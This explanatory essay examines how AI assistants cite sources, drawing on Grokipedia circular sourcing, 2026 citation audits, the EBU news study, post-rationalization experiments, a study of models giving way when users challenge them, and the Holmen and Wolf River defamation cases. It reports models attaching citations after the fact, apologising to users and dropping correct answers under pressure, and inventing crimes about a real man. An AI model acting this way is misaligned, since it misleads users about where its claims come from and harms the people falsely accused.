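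Musk would object that the perennial sources list is part of the bias he set out to correct. The outside ratings weaken this objection somewhat, because they also favour Wikipedia, though by a smaller margin. Triedman is a part-time contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation, but he and Mantzarlis released their data so that others can check the counts.

Grokipedia also does better on academic sites, which make up 19 of its 100 most cited sites compared with two of Wikipedia's, while Wikipedia relies more on newspapers. Most citations in both encyclopedias lead to sites that nobody has rated. The comparison also doesn't test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Grok could cite an excellent journal for something the journal never published, as chatbots did in the students' articles.

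### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing happens when a publication supports a claim by citing sources that got the claim from it. In the Alan MacMasters hoax, newspapers took the toaster story from Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia article then cited those newspapers.

Grokipedia can create circular citations without a hoaxer, because some of its footnotes lead to Grok's own earlier answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations that people had with Grok and shared on Musk's social network, X. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, states that a food contamination scandal had damaged public trust in Belgian institutions. The footnote links to a chat in which someone asked Grok for "dirt" on him. Grok ended its answer with a warning that some of it was speculative, but the article omits the warning. The claim may well be true, but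 the footnote shows only that Grok had written it before.

Circular sourcing spreads further if an assistant cites a Grokipedia page it finds on the web. Someone may then publish the assistant's answer, and another model can find that text and treat it as a separate source. A Wikipedia editor could also cite one of these pages without knowing where its facts came from. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia or sites that copy it, but the rule only works if editors can recognise a copy.

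Grokipedia's copies of Wikipedia articles are hard to recognise. More than half of its articles are labelled as coming from Wikipedia, yet only about one in 100,000 of its citations leads to a Wikimedia site. An assistant that retrieved both sites' articles on a subject might mistake them for independent sources if they agreed but had different footnotes.

Suppose a source gets a fact wrong with probability $e$, and a second source simply copies the first with probability $k$ and otherwise does its own research, with the same chance of error. The chance that both are wrong is

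$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e\,[k + (1-k)\,e]$$

If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If the second copies the first half of the time, this rises to 5.5%, and if it always copies, the second source adds nothing. An assistant that treats agreement between websites as confirmation needs to know which sites copy which, and it can't tell this from their web addresses alone.

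### Ruwiki's AI answers

Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia that Triedman and Mantzarlis call a "state-sanctioned" alternative to Russian Wikipedia, advertises a solution to some of these problems. In the promotional article *Who Gets Credit for the Knowledge in AI Responses*, Scott (2026) claims that academic institutions, libraries, archives and museums help write and review Ruwiki's articles on complex subjects, and that software tracks new research but editors decide what to include. According to Scott, Ruwiki's AI assistant bases its answers entirely on these verified articles and shows readers the full article with its footnotes.

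If that is accurate, the assistant can't pick up a blog or its own earlier answers from the open web. But a reader's trust then depends on the editors, and Scott doesn't name any of the institutions or explain how readers can dispute an article. Triedman and Mantzarlis cite a 2025 study by Trokhymovych and colleagues on "knowledge manipulation" in the Russian fork, which gives reason to doubt that its editors' checks are independent. An assistant built on Croatian Wikipedia during its years under far-right administrators could have matched its sources perfectly and still repeated that group's version of history.

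## What audits of assistants' citations found

Wiki Education's findings about unsupported citations came only from flagged student articles, so they do not show how often everyday assistants make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues tested AI search engines in 2023 and found that they often cited pages that did not support their sentences, according to Sielinski's *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026). Those systems are long out of date, but two larger audits in 2026 covered much newer models.

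### Whether cited pages support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models. The researchers, who work for the consulting firm PwC, connected each model to a web search tool, gave it difficult research questions and told it to write a report with links. A program split each report into sentences, matched every sentence with its links and fetched the linked pages. Each pair of a sentence and a page then went through three tests:

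1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the same subject as the sentence? A language model judges this from the page's first 5,000 characters.
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence? A language model judges this too. The pair fails if the page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

An assistant that says the bridge opened in 1931 and links to a page about its construction would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

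| Model | Links that open | Relevant pages | Pages that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
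| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the support test. Newer models did not always do better, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. The other three models, whose weights anyone can download, often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral Large produced one for only 17% of its questions.

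These percentages depend on the language model that did the judging. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they neither name the model nor report how often its decisions matched people's. In an earlier comparison of automatic judges, a strict one rejected about five times as many citations as a lenient one in the same answers.

The 5,000-character limit is another weakness, because it covers only about two printed pages. The paper mentions the limit only for the relevance test. If the support test used the same shortened text, it would have failed any citation whose evidence came after the cutoff.

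The way the program paired sentences with links may also have lowered the scores. It applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the assistant may not have meant it to cover. It also tested each link separately. If an assistant writes that the bridge opened in 1931 and cost £40,000, and cites one page for the date and another for the cost, both citations could fail because neither page contains both facts, even though the pages together fully support the sentence.

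The samples may also be small. The paper describes 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 and fit 30 exactly. If each model answered 30, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports. The models also ran inside PwC's research agent, so the results may not match what people see in ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Why more searching made citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. GPT-5.4 passed the support test 79% of the time with a limit of two, 46% with a limit of ten, and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 74% to 58%. The average drop from the lowest limit to the highest was 42 percentage points, though nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages.

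Part of this drop may come from the scoring. An agent that has read more pages can combine more of them in one sentence, and the scoring penalises such sentences because it tests each link separately. Claude's scores at limits of 50 and 70 calls match 30 out of 49 and 29 out of 47. If those are the real counts, differences of a few points between neighbouring limits could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's fall is much too large to be chance.

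*Who is the Agent to Blame?* offers a likely explanation for the rest. In this study, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. They could therefore tell whether an agent had introduced an error or inherited it. They sorted errors into four kinds:

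- The agent's input does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

Agents made fewer mistakes when they summarised one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher got 0.9% of such sentences wrong, and TrajectoryKit's got 14.9% wrong. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a search together, got 62% wrong. The three systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap, but citation errors do seem to arise when agents merge sources.

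In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. After the orchestrator was told not to use uncited information and was given the original excerpts instead of the researcher agent's notes, the share of claims that their citations supported rose by about five percentage points. These percentages are rough because the judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with people on 76% of 50 test sentences.

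### What people's own conversations contain

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analyzed 171,264 conversations from 613 people who had requested their chat histories under EU data protection law and donated them. The conversations came from ChatGPT (84%), Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants searched the web in only about 6% of their replies, so most replies had no retrieved sources to cite, though the share with searches was rising.

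The researchers also sent 1,000 of the donated opening prompts to four newer models: GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash. GPT-5.3 used search on 140 of the prompts and Claude on 825.

For answers that used a search, they split the text into single claims and looked for support in the pages the search had returned:

- The citation next to the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims.
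- Other citations in the same answer supported a further substantial share.
- Pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited supported 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
- No retrieved page supported roughly 15% to 20% of claims.

The ranges cover different platforms and both parts of the study, so they don't add up to 100%. The 53% is probably Grok's, which cited fewer than one page per searched answer in the donated conversations. These shares also can't be compared with PwC's, because PwC tested only sentences with a citation, while Amani and colleagues counted every claim.

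A claim that rests on an uncited page differs from an ungrounded claim because the assistant had evidence it could have linked to. A reader who checks every link in the answer still will not find that evidence. ChatGPT's ungrounded claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The model that gave these scores also searched the web for evidence, so it may have marked down true claims that are hard to find online.

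The support figures also rest on weak validation. Three people checked 30 examples and agreed with one another 78.2% of the time. Agreement beyond chance is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is what chance would produce. The reported $\kappa$ is only 0.167, which makes $p_e$ about 0.74. That happens when about 85% of the labels are the same. The automatic judges matched the majority of people 93% of the time, but a judge that gave the common answer every time would have done nearly as well.

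The researchers also used a different model as the judge for each platform, such as GPT-4o mini for ChatGPT and Claude Haiku 3.5 for Claude, to keep private conversations from passing between companies. The measured differences between platforms may therefore come from the judges.

Invented links were rare. Amani and colleagues counted a link as invented if the site reported that the page did not exist and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had no copy. By this test, invented links made up 2.0% of ChatGPT's citations to search results in the donated conversations, 1.7% of DeepSeek's, 1.1% of Claude's and 0.3% of Grok's. These figures are probably too high. About 97% of the ChatGPT links counted as invented had come from its search engine, so many were probably real pages that had since disappeared. On the other hand, the researchers could not check about a tenth of ChatGPT's links.

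### An unpublished source policy

Amani and colleagues found that each platform's search engine returns different websites most often. Reddit and YouTube supplied the most results for ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high for DeepSeek. According to the paper's main text, Claude's search returned neither, though a passage in the appendix seems to contradict this. Claude's most frequent sources included GitHub, Stack Overflow and Microsoft's documentation. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results.

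People use the platforms for different things, which could explain some of this in the donated conversations. But the search engines still differed when all four models received the same 1,000 prompts. In that test, ten sites supplied 47.8% of the results that GPT-5.3 received.

An assistant can't cite a page from its search results if the search never returns it, so these preferences are in effect a source policy, much like Wikipedia's source ratings, even if nobody decided on it. A user can't tell whether a site is missing because a company judged it unreliable, because the site blocks automated visitors, or because the ranking formula happens to favour others. Wikipedia's editors also exclude sources, but anyone can look up why they deprecated the *Daily Mail* and ask them to reconsider.

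Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported a case where such a policy would matter. Wikipedia editors could settle how to treat the outlet through one request for comment, but people who object to an assistant's use of it have to persuade each company separately and may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

The model then chooses which of the retrieved pages to cite. Amani and colleagues found that the sites it cites tend to rank higher on Tranco than the rest of its search results, and they call them more "authoritative". But Tranco measures popularity, and the *Daily Mail* had one of the most popular news sites in the world when Wikipedia's editors decided to stop citing it.

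A page's layout also affects how often a model cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) selected 113 pairs of pages that a GPT-5.4 agent had retrieved from the web, with both pages in each pair supporting the same fact. They wrote two versions of one page in each pair, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again with everything else unchanged. The version with headings received about half a citation more per answer, on top of an average of 2.69, though slight differences in wording between the versions may have contributed. The other page in the pair lost almost no citations, and the answer as a whole gained none.

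Selvam and Ghosh also tested the order of the search results. The model cited 85% of the pages that came first and 43% of those that came fifth. But moving a page up relative to its rival raised its citation rate by about 8 percentage points in one test, which could be chance, and did not raise it in another. Pages near the top seem to be cited mostly because they are more relevant.

Publishers already try to design pages that assistants will cite. If headings help, a site that doesn't check its facts can be cited ahead of a careful one that publishes plain text. A Wikipedia editor who preferred one source to another because of its formatting would be unlikely to persuade other editors on the noticeboard.

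### How assistants handled the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested assistants on questions about current affairs. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

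Gemini accounts for much of the 31% sourcing figure. In their full report, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of those from each of the other assistants. If the journalists judged equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 17%. The 31% figure therefore probably overstates ChatGPT's problems, and it badly understates Gemini's.

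This test followed up on an earlier one by the BBC. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the BBC found significant issues in 51% of answers in February 2025, compared with 37% in the later round. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the later test, since the average for all the broadcasters was 45%.

The organisers wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (DW, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). In July 2026, however, the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures when it called for stronger rules on AI companies (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe assistants in 2025. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers.

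A newer test had more favourable results. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes 30 questions that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based on false propaganda claims. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots were more likely than four search engines to challenge the false claims. However, the comparison does not measure whether the pages the chatbots linked to supported their corrections.

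Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can also get the facts right and still lend legitimacy to a conspiracy theory through poor context and judgement. Such an answer could pass every test of its citations.

### Citations attached after the claim

PwC's support test measures whether a citation is correct, not whether it is faithful, since a page can support a claim it did not help produce. The share of faithful citations cannot be higher than the share that truly passes a support test, and it may be much lower.

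Wallat and colleagues' figure of up to 57% post-rationalized citations comes from an experiment on one 2024 model, Cohere's Command R+. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited, added the phrase to a different passage and asked again. A model that had relied on the original passage should have kept citing it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but had not been cited before, and in 12% when it was random.

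Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

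This happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also showed why such tests need a control. If researchers add the phrase to a passage that the model already cites for something else, the model will usually keep citing that passage, so the continued citation proves nothing.

Their rates are lower than 57% partly because they counted every claim, whereas Wallat and colleagues counted only new answers that repeated the phrase. The models also differ greatly in size and training. Neither experiment tested a commercial assistant, so neither shows how often ChatGPT or Claude does this.

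The test may also exaggerate the problem a little. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, so adding four words made it nearly state the claim. Some of these citations may be reasonable readings of a passage the researchers had altered.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points, but a large improvement is unlikely. A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model identifies the passage it used.

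*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that outputs alone cannot reveal whether a citation is faithful, so it examines the model's internal workings. Its method, activation patching, replaces part of the model's internal activity during one run with activity from another and checks whether the citations change. This identifies the components that trigger a citation. Outsiders can't use this method on a commercial assistant because they have no access to its internals.

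How closely an answer resembles the pages it cites is an indirect measure of how much it drew on them. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, compared 602 prompts on three platforms. Perplexity cited an average of 16.35 sources per prompt, Google's AI search 12.06 and ChatGPT 6.88. But on a score that combines similar wording with how often and how early the answer cites a page, ChatGPT's sources averaged 0.27 and the others' about 0.06. Citing more sources evidently doesn't mean that an answer draws more on each one. The score can't prove that a page influenced the answer, since a page that happens to match what the model would have written without it would also score well.

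### Asking the same question again

An assistant may cite different pages when someone repeats a question. Sielinski, who works for IQRush, a company that measures how visible websites are in AI answers, wrote 200 questions on each of three consumer topics with ChatGPT's help. He submitted them to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The ranking of the most cited sites kept changing, although the cited pages themselves mostly stayed the same.

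In one sample of answers about running gear, the site Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations (margin of error 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4% to 8%). These ranges overlap enough that another sample could have put Runner's World first.

Selvam and Ghosh measured the part of this variation that comes from writing the answer rather than searching. They gave GPT-5.4 the same search results twice. In 15% of cases, it cited a particular page in one answer but not in the other. A live assistant also searches again each time, which adds variation.

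This makes it hard to check whether a company has fixed a bad citation. Suppose an assistant cites an unreliable page in a share $p$ of its answers to a question. The chance that $n$ fresh answers all omit it is

$$P(\text{no sighting}) = (1-p)^n$$

If the page appears in one answer in ten, someone who asks five times after complaining has a 59% chance of never seeing it, even if the company has changed nothing. They would have to ask 29 times to bring that chance below 5%. On Wikipedia, Ana can look at the town's article once and know whether Ben removed the footnote.

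### How rarely people click the links

The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The data covered 68,879 searches, according to PPC Land. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that need little further reading.

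These figures concern Google's summaries, not chatbots. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they check, and someone who clicks once a month could truthfully say yes.

The 1% is higher than Wikipedia's rate of about 0.3% of page views. But many readers see the same Wikipedia footnote, whereas a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so there may be only one person who could check its citations.

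## When a chatbot says something false about a person

A chatbot's false answer may have only one reader. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, was the reader when ChatGPT described him as a murderer. Many more people saw Google's false answers about Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, and some cancelled their contracts with it. The subject of a Wikipedia article can edit the article, but neither Holmen nor Wolf River could edit these answers. In March 2025 Holmen complained to a regulator and Wolf River sued Google.

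### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the European privacy group that brought the complaint for him. An acquaintance who recognised those details might well have believed the rest. Holmen said this possibility scared him most.

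ChatGPT apparently wrote the answer without searching the web, so the claim was not grounded in any document and Holmen had no source to dispute.

noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune its model, meaning to train it further, so that it stopped producing inaccurate results about him. It also suggested a fine. The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which Norway also applies. Fines under it can reach 4% of a company's global annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

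By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the internet when someone asks who a person is, and the murder story had stopped appearing. noyb doesn't present the update as a response to Holmen. DLN News (2025) reported that a couple more searches for his name produced other errors, though none about killing his children. The complaint was still pending then, and it is unclear whether the regulator has since ruled.

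### Wolf River Electric

In September 2024, Wolf River's employees found a claim about the company in an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google puts above its search results. According to the summary, the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River.

Unlike Holmen's answer, this one had sources. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, goes through the four links:

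- A *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales never states that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.
- A customer review on the website Angie's List mentions no such lawsuit.
- A 2022 announcement by the attorney general lists ten parties to a lawsuit, and Wolf River isn't one of them.
- A report by KROC News on that lawsuit doesn't mention Wolf River either.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that none of the sources mentioned Wolf River, but the complaint makes that claim only about the last two. Google's software seems to have combined pages about the company with pages about a lawsuit against other solar firms. Wikipedia's ban on original research forbids editors from combining sources this way. All four links concerned solar sales in Minnesota, so they would probably have passed PwC's relevance test but failed its support test.

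The story also varied from search to search. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies that had repaid customers more than $300,000 under court judgments. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

*Who pays when AI is wrong?* (The Star, 2025) reports that former customers told Wolf River they had left after reading on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state. One cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. According to PPC Land, Wolf River documented $388,000 in cancelled contracts. The company estimates its total losses at between $110 million and $210 million, and it would have to prove most of that sum without cancelled contracts as evidence.

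Several of Google's answers advised people to complain about Wolf River to the attorney general, and Wolf River learned that some customers had done so. Reddit users also repeated the false claim, and an assistant that searched the web afterwards could find their posts and count them as separate evidence.

Landymore reported in *Solar Company Sues Google for Giving Damaging Information in AI Overviews* that Google denied defaming the company and said it had "acted quickly to fix it". But on 11 November 2025, 14 months after the discovery, PPC Land found that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the lawsuit. Google may have fixed the answers to some searches and missed others.

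Ten months into the lawsuit, the courts had decided only where to hear it. Google had it transferred to federal court, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

### Five ways to object

Someone in Holmen's position can try five routes. Wolf River could try only four, because the GDPR protects people and not companies.

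| Route | Who decides | Reasons | What later users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting in the conversation | The model that wrote the answer | Machine-written, and possibly not the real ones | Normally no change |
| Feedback button | The company | Normally none | Possibly a change, which outsiders can't trace |
| Company form or letter | The company | Sometimes, to the person who asked | Possibly a block or a new answer |
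| Right to rectification | The company, then a regulator | Yes, if the regulator rules | Whatever the regulator orders and the company can carry out |
| Defamation suit | A court | Yes, unless the parties settle or go to private arbitration | An answer without the claim, if the court forbids it and the company complies |

The first route costs nothing and takes seconds, so it is the one most people will use.

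### How models respond to a challenge

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues tested how 14 models respond when a user disputes an answer. They wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered every question once. The researchers then challenged that same answer in several ways and recorded each reply, so that any difference between replies came from the challenge.

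They used six kinds of challenge:

1. The claim is false ("That's completely false").
2. The claim has no evidence behind it ("That's baseless").
3. The model lacks knowledge or ability ("Your reasoning is flawed").
4. The answer contradicts what experts accept.
5. The model has no right to give advice ("You're not qualified to advise on this").
6. The advice could do harm.

Each kind of challenge came in a mild, a medium and a strong wording. Some kinds suit only some questions, and the last two were used only with questions asking for advice. This gave 2,310 combinations of question and challenge, and 32,340 replies from the 14 models. A language model then sorted the replies by what happened to the original claim, whether the replying model deferred to someone else, how it treated the user, and what support it offered.

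The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. But in 85% of replies they apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side, and they pushed back openly in only 2.3%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those replies kept the original claim. In one example, a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and the model agreed, apologised and gave 1989 again.

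Apologies appeared in 22.5% of replies to mildly worded challenges and 42.4% of replies to strongly worded ones, so users can't take an apology as a sign that the answer has changed.

Complaints about missing evidence made models slightly more likely to keep their claims. Compared with the average for each kind of question, they kept factual claims 4.8 percentage points more often, explanations 2.8 points more often and advice 9.4 points more often. That could have been good behaviour if the models had answered with evidence, but across all six challenges only 12% of replies named a source, while 56% offered reasoning.

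The study is a limited guide to what happens when a user asks for a source, because the models had no search tool. In the researchers' examples, the model is also accused of having no grounds for a claim, but never asked where the claim came from. An assistant with search might well find a page if asked, but it could be attaching that page afterwards to a claim from its training.

Models differed a great deal, and the more capable ones were not consistently firmer:

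- GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek's 7B model in 40%.
- Grok 4.1 and the two Qwen models kept their claims 25 to 28 points more often than average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, kept theirs 24 to 31 points less often.
- Grok 4.1 named evidence 50 points more often than average, while Mistral 7B mostly just repeated itself.
- Told that a claim was false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it 23 points more often than it usually did, and DeepSeek's 7B model 25 points less often.

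Even GPT-5.2 held up less well when users warned that its advice could do harm, keeping that advice unchanged 24.5 percentage points less often than usual. It almost never dropped a claim, so it must mostly have softened its advice instead.

The reply labels are only moderately reliable. Two people who labelled the same replies agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had been kept, softened, dropped or replaced, and the automatic judge agreed with a person about as often. The distinction between keeping a claim and giving it up is more reliable than the one between keeping and softening it. Each conversation stopped after a single challenge, and all the models are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

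### Why a model that gives way is not contestable

About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, according to a separate check by two newer models. The challenges ignored this, so most of those users were objecting to a right answer. Suppose a first answer is right with probability $c$, and the model drops a wrong answer with probability $a$ and a right one with probability $b$ when a user objects. The chance that a dropped answer was wrong is

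$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{dropped}) = \frac{(1-c)\,a}{(1-c)\,a + c\,b}$$

Suppose $c$, the share of the model's answers that are correct, is 96%, and that when users challenge its answers, the model drops 60% of the wrong ones but only 15% of the right ones (invented rates). The model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones quite well, but about six of every seven users who make it back down have talked it out of a correct answer.

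A private person who disputes a claim about their own life is much more likely to be right. Models have little training text about most people, and Holmen knew he had not killed anyone. But the model can't verify who is typing. If it withdraws an accusation whenever a user insists, Ana's corrupt mayor can just as easily get a true one withdrawn.

The next user would see no difference in either case. If Holmen had objected and received an apology, someone else asking about him could still have got the murder story, with no sign that anyone had disputed it. noyb points out that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so an objection might influence a later model, but nobody could trace how.

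Making the model's concessions permanent would be worse, because whoever pushed hardest would decide what everyone else reads, and an organised group could push hardest. Ben can get a sentence about the bridge removed from Wikipedia because he can point to a page that contradicts it and other editors can check that page. Persistence alone is not supposed to win the argument there. A model that gives way meets only part of Abiri's principle of contestation. Users can challenge an answer, but the model that wrote it also reviews the challenge, and any redress is limited to that conversation.

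This also means a model that keeps its answer when challenged isn't necessarily harder to contest than one that changes it. If it also showed the passage it relied on and told the user where to send an objection, it would help Holmen more than a model that apologised.

### Telling the company

A feedback button is the next easiest route. The company learns from a thumbs-down that somebody disliked an answer, but often not which claim was false or how the user knows. The user normally hears nothing back. Because the chatbot's answers vary, asking again is a poor way to check whether anything has changed.

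A form or letter lets the person name the false claim and attach proof, but it doesn't oblige the company to fix anything. In a German case this year, two publishers in Munich sent Google a formal legal warning about an AI Overview that linked them to fraud. According to PPC Land, a search after the warning, on 10 February 2026, produced a summary much like the earlier ones.

noyb had asked OpenAI in 2024 to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presumes that the figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It could only block the data on certain prompts.

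Abiri suggests that when a decision has serious consequences, people should get a short letter explaining the reasons in plain language and a predictable way to ask for a review. OpenAI did give a reason, but it was deciding a request made to itself, and its reason was essentially that its product could not do what the law requires.

### Blocking a name and correcting a claim

A correction replaces a false claim with a true one. If OpenAI had corrected the date of birth, later users would have seen the right date. A block stops certain text from appearing without changing the model. Users see no date, and the wrong one can come back if someone words the question in a way the block doesn't cover.

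Blocking a whole name does more damage because it hides true information along with the false and affects everybody who shares the name. If an assistant refused to discuss the mayor because of one false bribery story, voters could no longer ask it about the mayor's budget.

In Holmen's case, though, a block would have prevented most of the harm. The murder story has no true version, so the chatbot should say nothing about it. Wikipedia's editors reason similarly when they immediately remove a badly sourced accusation against a living person. But they remove one sentence and leave the rest of the article, and the page history normally shows who removed it and why. Someone who runs into a block can't tell whether the company hid something or there was no answer to give, and has no record to appeal against.

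The web search that OpenAI added works differently from both. The model may be unchanged, but it can now draw on web pages, so later users can see a better answer. This works well for people with accurate pages about them. A private person may have none, or only news reports about the false accusation. An assistant has to read those reports carefully to avoid repeating the accusation, and the answers about Wolf River show how badly software can mix up who is accused of what.

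### The right to rectification

Under the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them, and can complain to a national regulator if it refuses. They don't have to show that anyone believed the false claim or that it cost them money. This helps Holmen, because he may have been the only person to receive the story.

OpenAI displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. noyb argues that the notice can't cancel the duty to be accurate, and that the duty covers data inside the model as well as data that users see. On this view, blocking a false statement from users is not enough, because it remains in the system.

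However, there may have been no stored falsehood to correct. noyb itself describes these models as predicting the next most likely word. ChatGPT may have picked up Holmen's family details in training and made up the crimes as it wrote. In that case, a regulator could only order OpenAI to prevent the output, through further training or a filter. If the story was stored in the model, noyb accepts that nobody could be sure of erasing it without retraining the whole model.

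Holmen can't easily find out which is true. The GDPR also gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them, and noyb says OpenAI doesn't comply with it. A regulator could investigate, which is an advantage over the other routes, and could give reasons that apply to other people's complaints. An investigation could take years, though, and meanwhile the company decides what users see.

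### Suing for defamation

Unlike the other deciders, a court can hear both sides in public and order a company to stop repeating a claim. When people searched for either of the two publishers' names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, they got a summary that falsely linked the company to fraud. In 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction and held Google directly responsible for the claims, as UTS (2026) reported.

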